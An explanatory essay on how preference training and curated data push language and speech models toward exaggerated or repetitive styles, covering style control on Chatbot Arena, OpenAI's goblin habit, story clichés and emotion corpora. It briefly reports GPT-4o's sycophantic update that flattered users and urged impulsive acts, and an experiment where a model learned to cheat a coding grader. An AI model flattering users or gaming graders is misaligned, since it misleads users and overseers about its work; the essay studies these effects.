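A preference for familiar answers should make each answer bland, because it pulls the policy towards the answer that is already most likely under the base model, which is a prototype, with a k near 1. In the main example in *Verbalized Sampling*, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. The joke is ordinary rather than exaggerated, but it comes up too often.

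Typicality bias also can't explain why reward models favoured jargon. One of the rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues says that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", an unusual way to say that it helps blood pressure. That sentence is much closer to a caricature of expertise than to typical writing, and a judge would have to reward technical terms for their own sake to prefer it.

However, a bland choice can become a kind of exaggeration when a model repeats it across many answers. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained on preference pairs to write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it kept naming the doctor Amelia. The name is fine in any one story, and the excess shows only when someone counts how often it appears and compares the total with stories by people. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a definition of "slop" as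 wording that appears orders of magnitude more often in models' output than in human writing, including character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions.

### When the chosen answer always comes from the same model

Some preference pairs are labelled without comparing the answers. In a method called delta learning, a large and a small model from the same family both answer each prompt, and the large model's answer is always labelled as preferred. The method is cheap, and the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, have used it. The larger model usually writes better answers, but it also has its own habits of style, which predict the label just as well as quality does.

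Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well. Suppose the large model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its answers, and the small model in a share p_r. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when both answers have it or both lack it, identifies the chosen answer with an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

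Suppose a large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and a small one in 30%. Picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the large model's answer 75% of the time from formatting alone. Only the large model's answer has bullet points in 56% of pairs, and guessing is right in half of the 38% where the two answers match. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't make this rule less accurate, because the difference in how often they use bullet points stays the same.

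An overall gap of zero isn't safe either, because gaps on different kinds of task can cancel out. For example, the large model might use more headings than the small one for maths and fewer for code. A model in training can distinguish maths from code and exploit each gap separately.

The gaps were large. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 82% of pairs from the Qwen3 models and 87% of pairs from the Gemma 2 models, compared with 55% in the original dataset, which drew on many models and used an AI judge to rank their answers. In pairs from the OLMo 2 models, the chosen answers did not tend to be longer, but their formatting distinguished them from the rejected ones. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 features of formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, in answers to school maths problems. Given one chosen and one rejected answer at random, it ranked the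 chosen one higher 83% of the time for one pair of models. For a second pair, which the researchers included as an extreme case, it did so every time.

A small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points on four benchmarks when trained on the original dataset, but lost 0.1 points when trained on single-pair data, in which the answers came from only two models. Models trained on single-pair data became about 27% better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, but no better at the tasks. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average gain for three of the four models tested, though not to the level of the original data.

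This is good evidence that the pairs contain a stylistic shortcut, but indirect evidence that models use it. Curci and colleagues didn't test whether removing the stylistic differences improved training, and they didn't count the bullet points in the trained models' answers. Speech generators could have the same problem. In the preference pairs that Hu and colleagues used for Qwen3-TTS, a Gemini speech generator produced the chosen clips, so any mannerism of the Gemini voice would also have predicted which clip was chosen.

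### Separating style from substance in votes

The largest public record of people's taste in chatbot answers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site added style to the calculation:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)}}$$

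Here s is the strength of each chatbot, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight voters give to that difference. LMSYS included a separate z and γ for length, lists, headings and bold text. Each z is the difference divided by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when added to a 20-token answer than to a 500-token one.

Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer would beat an otherwise equal answer 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

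Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th in the rankings, Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

In the controlled pairs, people liked structure and disliked length, but the extra length was padding. A longer answer on Chatbot Arena may contain more information, which could explain why these votes seem to contradict the controlled pairs. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. Style control can't separate length from quality, so it may penalise chatbots for being thorough.

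The site, now called Arena, later added emojis and tone to the adjustment, using a Gemini model to classify each chatbot's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them, and a requested insult is not a caricature. These figures are also observational, so cheerful answers may win because they are better in other ways.

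Taste in style also depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site stopped adjusting for style by default in its ranking of chatbots that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

### When a liking for style is a mistake

People may, however, want structure and warmth. A textbook on RLHF published by Manning argues that style has lasting value to readers and is closely tied to the information. It gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose high scores on Chatbot Arena many people attribute to a more entertaining personality. The book considers it a real benefit if training makes a chatbot more fun to use.

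The reply is right about structure, at least where the judge is concerned, because people favoured lists as much as the reward models did. It may also be right about warmth.

Ranking sites also correct for influences other than style. In May 2026 Arena began adjusting some of its votes for a tendency to favour the answer on the left of the screen. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as for length and formatting. Adjusting for length or warmth can discard something that voters valued, whereas adjusting for screen position loses nothing, because nobody wants an answer for being on the left.

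The reply fails when style outweighs qualities that matter more to the user. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that chatbots used as judges gave style more weight than accuracy and safety. A user who learned that the well-presented answer was false would presumably want to change their vote. The reply also doesn't cover padding, which the reward models favoured but people judging the same pairs did not.

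A vote on a single pair of answers also can't record how people react to a style after seeing it repeatedly. A visitor to Arena usually compares two answers and moves on. A very cheerful opening may deserve to win 64% of those comparisons and still irritate someone who reads it forty times a day. Preference data could therefore accurately represent what people want from each answer and still produce a chatbot that they find overdone.

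## How a rewarded style spreads through a language model

The fourth premise requires both that the judge overvalues a style and that the policy overproduces it. Rewards are one way for a language model to pick up a habit. It can also pick one up during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when it learns to imitate written example answers. Developers sometimes reuse a model's own outputs as examples, so a habit from one round of training can appear in the data for the next. These routes tend to overlap in deployed chatbots.

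### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across a few of them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The creatures appeared in metaphors and didn't seem alarming at the time. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the company and its users noticed an even bigger rise.

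This time the mentions had an obvious source. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one, "Nerdy", had a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation) describing a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy's rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

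OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its models to adopt these personalities, with a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. To test that reward, the company had its coding tool, Codex, compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward tended to score the outputs containing either word higher.

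The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute increases could still differ greatly. To use invented figures, the share of answers mentioning goblins might rise from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.

OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which playful answers earn rewards and some of them mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of its outputs then become examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which strengthens the habit further. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

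OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave the Codex version a standing instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the question.

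### Whether the goblins are caricature

A user who picks the Nerdy personality has asked for playful language, and the prompt tells the model not to take itself too seriously, even on weighty subjects. One goblin in such an answer is therefore not a caricature. Repeated goblins are more likely to be caricature, because a playful teacher would vary the jokes. Goblins also appeared for users who hadn't chosen Nerdy, in answers that didn't call for playfulness. This is caricature in the second sense, a real trait in the wrong place. The 175% figure compares the model only with earlier versions of ChatGPT, so we don't know how far its use of goblins exceeds that of playful people.

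Developers sometimes write the exaggeration into the personality themselves. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes training three open models to adopt 11 personalities, each based on about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous personality is about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics. A model that followed this too closely would joke at the wrong moments even if its judge made no mistakes.

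OpenAI doesn't explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. Perhaps the outputs with goblins were also more playful in other ways, and the reward favoured those instead. Rewriting the same answers with and without goblins, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon, would have separated the two explanations. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how many points a goblin added to the score. OpenAI also doesn't describe a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so it's unclear how much of the rise the reward caused.

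Chance may partly explain why the model settled on goblins. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) had a small language model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and trained it on those ratings. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended with very different personalities, including a lover of the universe, a Party loyalist and one that produced jumbles of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this a toy project, and its judge changed along with the model being trained, which may not have been true of OpenAI's judge. Still, it is an example of a feedback loop settling on an odd style that nobody chose.

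### Learning a habit under one prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how mentions of goblins spread. They had a model answer ordinary user requests and mention a goblin every time, then trained small models to imitate these answers. They trained each small model with a single system prompt, then tested it with others.

One of the training prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The model trained with it mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, where they were 62 percentage points more common than under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", goblins became common under other prompts too. Qwen3-4B mentioned them in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60% and 51%.

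Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model has a default persona, which influences its answers under every prompt. Training with a generic prompt changes the model's behaviour across all prompts because a generic prompt is close to the default, whereas training with an unusual persona mostly changes that persona.

Earlier training made a large difference to how far the habit spread. Models that learned it only under other specific prompts mentioned goblins in 64% of answers under their training prompt and 0.4% under the rest. The researchers then repeated the training on models that had already learned the habit without a system prompt. Goblin mentions under the other prompts rose from 46% to 68% of answers, although this second round never used those prompts.

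ChatGPT may have followed a similar course. If reused outputs had already taught the model to mention goblins in ordinary answers, further training with the Nerdy prompt could have made goblins more common everywhere. But Zhao and colleagues used imitation to teach the goblin habit, and rewards may spread a habit more easily. In another of their experiments, a model was rewarded for solving coding problems under a prompt about being an expert programmer, and it learned to cheat the grader. It cheated 50% of the time under that prompt and between 42% and 55% of the time under three others, one of which forbade cheating. The Nerdy reward could therefore have spread the goblin habit even if no outputs were reused.

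A KL penalty can limit the spread if it applies to the right prompts. The researchers penalised Qwen3-4B for changing its answers when it had no system prompt, while training it to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt. The share of answers mentioning goblins fell from 39% to 4.5% under other prompts, but goblins stayed common under the training prompt.

### Training on people's approval

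A thumbs-up from a user is a much vaguer reward than a score for nerdiness. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and calls the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. Being supportive is a good quality in an assistant, but this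 model was supportive in the wrong places. The episode can't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations, and says only that each change may have played a part.

Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena, the ranking site also known as Chatbot Arena, is a less clear case from the same month. LMArena said in a statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta had customised the entry to optimise for human preference and should have made this clearer. Meta's announcement, also quoted by Willison, had called it an "experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* says the site didn't specifically forbid customised entries. The entry dropped from second place to fifth when the site adjusted for style, according to The Decoder. Meta's public version did much worse,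 and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a post that puts it in 32nd place. These results fit the idea that developers can train a model towards voters' taste in style. However, the two versions may differ in other ways, and an entry that still ranks fifth after the adjustment probably had strengths besides formatting.

Experiments give clearer evidence that rewarding a trait increases it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes training a model on preference pairs with an added reward for a chosen trait. The more weight this reward had, the more the model showed the trait, though its accuracy on other tasks fell slightly. The method barely changed general sycophancy, apparently because the preference pairs contained too little information about it.

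### A lighthouse keeper named Elias

Stories are useful for studying how models copy examples, because names and settings are easy to count. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examines 20,000 stories that four models wrote in response to "Write a story" and four similar prompts. Just over half of the stories featured a lighthouse, about a quarter had a character named Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: "lighthouse", the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and seven occupations such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian.

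Hamilton and Mimno studied OLMo 3, one of the few models with public training data, to find the source. They used a classifier to identify the fiction in that data, then compared how often each word occurred in that fiction, in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the models' own stories. The table gives some of the results for OLMo in uses per million words.

| Word | Novels | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | Stories written by OLMo |
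|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 108 | 6,625 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 53 | 893 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 10 | 1,959 |

The post-training data, used after the initial training on general text, contained 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 (about 4%) included any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the preference pairs and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The researchers counted only the chosen story in each preference pair, so their figures don't show whether lighthouses were rarer in the rejected stories, which would have to be true for the choices to favour lighthouses.

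*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, the study of overused names mentioned earlier, describes Hamilton and Mimno's work as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source. That description is too strong, because they compared frequencies but didn't remove the 3,053 stories and retrain the model. They leave the cause open, though they wonder whether training steers models away from the many stories in the data with copyrighted characters or adult content, which would leave harmless ones such as those about lighthouses.

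The 4% probably understates how much these stories matter for a bare request like "Write a story", which leaves every choice to the model, whereas a request for fan fiction supplies the characters. Optimisation can also enlarge a small share very quickly. Suppose a reference model writes stories with these words 4% of the time and β is 0.1. By the formula for the best policy, a reward lead of about half a point would raise the share to 88%, even though a story with that lead would win only 63% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. A mild preference could therefore be enough, but this calculation doesn't show that one existed.

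### Banning the favourite names

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (November 2026) tests whether a ban removes such habits, using 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. On average, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. Real-world popularity doesn't fully explain the models' favourites. Even Leo, the most common name in French for both characters and newborns, belonged to 16.6% of the characters but only 0.7% of newborns.

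The researchers then gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The chance of a shared name fell to about 1.6%, but new favourites appeared. Gemma 3 named 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters before, named 78 Zorvath. In English, the share of names found in US records of real given names fell from 52% to 20%. The researchers call this shift to new names the "balloon effect", although most of the repetition disappeared. The effect also appeared in a version of Gemma that other researchers had fine-tuned to avoid overused phrases. If jokes behave like names, filtering out goblins could lead to another favourite.

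A method that kept a running count of names and rejected overused ones lowered the chance to 0.4%. Three readers, including the study's first author, compared stories from this method with ordinary ones without knowing which was which. They showed no significant preference for either set of names, though the test was small.

### Which stage of training changes the style

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 through its training on 15 kinds of task. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

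| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety by imitating examples from two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning and regained some variety from a wider set of examples, then lost much of it again when it trained on preference pairs. Imitating examples can therefore narrow a model's answers before any reward is applied. RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept nearly all its variety, but it had no reward for creative writing, so this doesn't show what a reward for style would do.

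Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. In creative writing, the Think version's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning, and an AI judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. These measurements of mode collapse don't show whether the stories exaggerate anything.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, looked for a recognisable style by giving base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings to continue. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of those from base models. But detectors are presumably trained largely on chatbot text, so they may be worse at spotting text from base models. *From Context Shift to Stylistic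 Collapse* (2026) compares four pairs of base and post-trained models and reports no significant difference in how far the two kinds depart from human style. It attributes the departure to the original training on next-word prediction, which strengthens common patterns at the expense of rarer ones. Both results could be right if the detectors respond to features that the second study didn't count.

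### A phrase in and out of place

Counting how often a phrase appears doesn't show whether each use was called for. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined this for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which readers associate with chatbots. The phrase makes sense when somebody might believe X. In one of the paper's examples, a commentary says that Lionel Messi's World Cup title came not because he finally won but because of a redemption that took more than twenty years, although nobody had suggested the first explanation.

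Five commercial models used the phrase 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers, though the human writers had answered different prompts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified 307 of the models' uses, and the researchers audited its labels. The phrase was correct but unnecessary in 52.8% of these uses, compared with 33.3% of 33 human uses. The models' use of the phrase is therefore a fairly good example of caricature in both senses, although the human sample is small.

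Judges seem to encourage the "not X, but Y" construction. Three of the five reward models that Peng and colleagues tested usually scored it higher than "Y, not X", even where the contrast was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, favoured keeping the contrast over deleting it, and its preference was no stronger where the context called for a contrast. In two public preference datasets, chosen answers were 15% and 27% more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction.

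The phrase also became more common after SFT in all five families of open models, and more common still after training on preference pairs in the two families that have such a version. But 10 of the 12 open models in the study still used it less often than people did. Only the commercial models clearly overused it, and their training data aren't public. To test the cause directly, Peng and colleagues propose retraining a model on preference pairs with only this phrase edited, then checking how often the model uses it and whether the context calls for it.

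## What data curation can and cannot correct

Developers can try to remove exaggeration from recordings, the labels people give them, preference pairs, or the examples a generator imitates. The most direct correction seems to be replacing actors with people who really feel something, though ordinary conversation contains little strong emotion, so someone has to search for it.

### Searching ordinary talk for emotion

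In *Building A Naturalistic Emotional Speech Corpus by Retrieving Expressive Behaviors*, Mariooryad, Lotfian and Busso (2014) tested the search method that later produced MSP-Podcast. They trained emotion detectors on IEMOCAP's recordings of actors and on SEMAINE's recordings of people talking to someone playing a character meant to provoke them. The detectors then ranked 157,959 clips of American telephone conversations recorded for speech recognition research. People hired online labelled the 100 clips ranked most emotional and 50 random ones. By majority vote, 24% of the top-ranked clips were neutral, compared with 54% of the random clips.

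The emotional speech that the search found was mostly excited and positive. Happiness was the most common label among the top-ranked clips, and many contained laughter. The detectors were trained only to separate emotional speech from neutral speech, so the search did not specifically target sadness or anger. For MSP-Podcast, the team ranked clips separately for particular emotions and for levels of arousal, valence and dominance.

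Early feedback on MSP-Podcast still included concerns that recognisers would bias the selection of clips. Busso and colleagues responded by building a test set, Test 2, without the ranking step. They had people label every usable clip from 117 podcasts. Comparing the labels in Test 2 with those in the training set gives some idea of what the ranking changed.

| Label | Training set, mostly ranked by recognisers | Test 2, no ranking |
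|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30.2% | 45.8% |
| Happiness | 21.9% | 18.9% |
| Anger | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| Sadness | 10.8% | 3.9% |
| Surprise | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Contempt | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Disgust | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Fear | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Anger is almost four times as common in the training set as in Test 2, and sadness is nearly three times as common. The four rarest emotions are, if anything, rarer there. Perhaps the recognisers had too few examples of fear or contempt to learn to find them. The podcasts in Test 2 may also have covered calmer subjects.

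Adding more angry speech to a corpus doesn't have to make its anger exaggerated. Raters' arousal scores for MSP-Podcast have a single peak near the middle of the scale, and Busso and colleagues note that clips with the same label range from cold anger to hot anger. These findings count against the idea that the recognisers selected only theatrical voices, but they can't show how much quiet anger the recognisers missed. Researchers could check by comparing the arousal ratings of the 538 angry clips in Test 2 with those of the 22,609 in the training set. If the training clips were clearly more aroused, the search would have reintroduced the old bias.

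Vlasenko and Wendemuth suggest having many annotators pick out the most expressive spontaneous clips, then training on these together with acted ones. This would almost certainly bring the exaggeration back. They found that such clips are comparable with acted speech, so even the spontaneous part of the corpus would have much of the intensity of acted speech.

### Fear, bots and consent

After ten years of work, MSP-Podcast has 267,905 clips, of which 1,943 are labelled as fear. At the average clip length, the fear clips total about three hours.

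Its labels also needed repair. In September 2021 the team noticed that online workers were taking labelling tasks as soon as they appeared, and that some marked every clip in a batch "happy". The researchers suspected bots, so they secured their website and hired students instead. They later discarded 44,968 annotations from 430 online workers. The students received weekly reports on their agreement with one another. Those who agreed too little had to relabel the clips where they had disagreed with the consensus, and the website then showed them the others' answers. This catches carelessness, but it may also teach people to give the conventional answer for an ambiguous voice.

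Almost all of the podcasts carry licences that let anyone copy and adapt them. But the publisher grants the licence, and a guest who cried on a show hasn't necessarily agreed to have the recording used as a labelled example of sadness. Actors can agree in advance, which is one reason new corpora still use them.

For instance, for *Dialogs*, Shigabeev and Latyshev (2026) recorded 20.6 hours of Russian conversation by three professional puppet-theatre actors, who consented to its public release. The actors sat facing each other and could depart from prompts written with GPT-3.5's help. This setup is closer to the re-enacted radio interviews than to the isolated sentences of RAVDESS. Listeners found the recordings more expressive than two Russian corpora of read speech, but nobody asked them whether the actors exaggerated.

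Using actors didn't solve the problem of rare emotions either. The corpus has nearly six hours of happy speech, 19 minutes of anger and 9 minutes of fear. Three annotators labelled each clip, and when all three disagreed, Shigabeev and Latyshev kept whichever label was rarest in the corpus. Some of the clips labelled as fear may therefore have sounded fearful to only one of the three annotators.

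Synthetic voices avoid the problems of scarcity and consent. *EmoNet-Voice* (Schuhmann, 2025) introduced more than 4,500 hours of generated speech covering 40 emotions, including sensitive ones that recordings often lack. But the clips simulate actors playing scenes, so a judge trained on them would learn how a generator imitates acting. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) also warns that synthetic speech often differs from spontaneous speech in its melody and in how neighbouring sounds blend.

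### Keeping the listeners' disagreement

Developers who can't replace their recordings can still label them differently. Most corpora label each clip with its listeners' most common answer. A soft label keeps all the votes, so if three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the clip is labeled 60% joy and 40% surprise.

*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli et al., 2026) tested soft labels on Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus in which 431 people acted seven emotions. Five listeners labelled each of the 6,902 clips. All five agreed on only 26% of the clips, and when they did, they always named the emotion the speaker intended. A team that kept only the unanimous clips would have apparently perfect labels but would discard about three quarters of the recordings.

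The researchers trained small classifiers on top of existing speech models, using either the most popular label for each clip or all the listeners' votes (soft labels). Soft labels cut the KL divergence between the listeners' votes and the classifier's probabilities from 1.22 to 0.51, and from 2.12 to 0.67 on clips where the vote was tied. The average accuracy per emotion of the classifiers' first choices hardly improved, rising from 73.1% to 73.6%.

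Results for spontaneous speech are similar. In *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, Omidi and Hansen (2026) trained recognisers on MSP-Podcast, whose raters had chosen one main emotion and any others they heard. Soft labels that gave 90% of their weight to the main emotions and 10% to the others reduced the divergence from 1.67 to 0.81 on Test 1, the corpus's largest test set, but macro-F1 stayed at about 0.29. On the most ambiguous clips, macro-F1 rose from 0.145 with ordinary labels to only 0.175, and on those in Test 2 it barely changed.

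Omidi and Hansen got their best macro-F1 on Test 1, 0.348, by training the recogniser on the less ambiguous half of the clips first and adding the rest in stages. Clear examples can therefore be useful early in training without making up the whole corpus. By contrast, the first recognisers for the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), another new acted collection, were trained only on clips with annotator agreement of at least 0.71.

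Soft labels make a judge better at predicting what listeners hear, but they could make it worse as a reward. Suppose everyone hears a bellow as angry, while 60% of people hear a tight, quiet voice as angry and 40% hear it as neutral. Ordinary labels would mark both clips as angry. A judge that has learned the soft labels perfectly gives the bellow a 100% probability of being angry and the quiet voice 60%. If developers use that probability as the reward and β is 0.1, the best policy raises the ratio of bellows to quiet voices in its output 55-fold.

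The remedy is to reward a voice for matching a requested mixture of emotions. If the request is for 60% angry and 40% neutral, and the reward is the negative of the divergence from that mixture, a voice that the judge considers 99% angry scores about 1.2 points less than a quieter one that matches the request. The smoothed labels in RRPO, which made 92% the ideal, are a mild version of the same idea.

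Individual votes are also scarce. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for speech models, limits its analysis of soft labels to five datasets because the others don't provide individual ratings. Even where votes exist, five can be too few to reveal disagreement. If 60% of people would hear anger in a clip, all five raters on a panel will call it angry about 8% of the time. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) argues for labels from several human raters, citing a finding that language models can't make up for missing votes.

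### How strong, and how fitting

A listener who votes "angry" doesn't say whether the speaker is overdoing it. Finding that out requires asking listeners separately how intense the delivery is and whether it suits the situation.

Researchers have begun to collect intensity ratings. Psychology experts rated how strong each emotion sounded in the EmoNet-Voice test set, and *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) extends soft labels to cover intensity as well as category. In speech generation, *Emo-LiPO* (2026) notes that earlier preference training mostly selects the better clip without representing the order of intensities, so it changes strength only indirectly. Its method ranks several levels of intensity, which trains the generator to distinguish mild anger from rage. But ranking alone doesn't set how strong each level should be, so a generator could put five degrees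 of anger in the right order and still make all five too strong.

A failure of appropriateness is closer to the second sense of caricature, a real trait in the wrong place. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) reports that some clips from the speech generator IndexTTS2 had a very strong emotion completely different from the one the story called for. The researchers used a Gemini model to sort the clips, and IndexTTS2 had the most clips with a wrong or opposite emotion. When they supplied the surrounding story, the share of such clips fell sharply. The generator could apparently produce the right emotions but had too little information to choose between them. If so, removing intense recordings from its training data would have been the wrong fix.

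*Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (2026) introduces a dataset for training models to judge whether expressive speech suits its context. It pairs Mandarin performances with descriptions of the surrounding story and human ratings on fifteen scales, including appropriateness. A judge trained on these ratings could give a low score to a voice that sobs over a late parcel. However, because the examples are performances, the judge may learn a dramatic standard of appropriateness.

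Developers can also train the judge on overacted examples marked as bad. In the Cantonese experiment with speech for older adults, Han and colleagues ranked the generator's own exaggerated output below the professionals' recordings, which stopped the excessive pauses. For emotion, a team could stretch the pitch and loudness of a spontaneous angry clip to a k of 1.5 and train the judge to score the original higher. The judge might learn to detect the software instead of the exaggeration, so the team could put the original through the same software, stretching it and then shrinking it back.

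### Making the exaggerated answer lose

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation to try to repair the reward models they had studied. For each stylistic feature, they found preference pairs in the Skywork data in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They paired the rewritten rejected answer with the original chosen one, then trained the reward models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

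Suppose the question is about the health benefits of exercise. The chosen answer names three benefits in plain words, and the rejected one says only that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and weight. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to say that physical activity "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". Suppose also, with invented scores, that the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.0 and the plain rejected answer 0.5, and adds 0.8 for jargon. The rewritten answer then scores 1.3, and under the Bradley–Terry rule the reward model predicts only a 43% chance that the chosen answer wins.

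Because the chosen answer is labeled the winner, training raises its score and lowers the rewritten answer's score. The subject varies across many such pairs, but the losing answer always contains jargon, so reducing the jargon bonus improves the predictions for every pair. If the bonus shrinks to 0.1, the rewritten answer scores 0.6 and the chosen one is predicted to win 60% of the time.

The method worked fairly well. Miscalibration, the rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often the models and people preferred the version with more of a feature fell by about half, from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

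The averages combine very different results for individual features. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the increases as overcorrection, because the reward models hadn't favoured lists or flattery more than people did.

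Pairs in which the response with a list always loses teach the reward model that fewer lists are better. They can't teach it that a list suits assembly instructions but not an answer to "Should I call my sister back?" Developers would also need pairs in which the response with a list is better, and people would have to decide which pairs those are.

A second possible shortcut is that a reward model could lower its loss by learning to penalize GPT-4o's phrasing, since GPT-4o wrote the losing answer in every new pair but usually not the winning one. The controlled test pairs wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the repaired reward model, so the effect on the chatbot's style is unknown.

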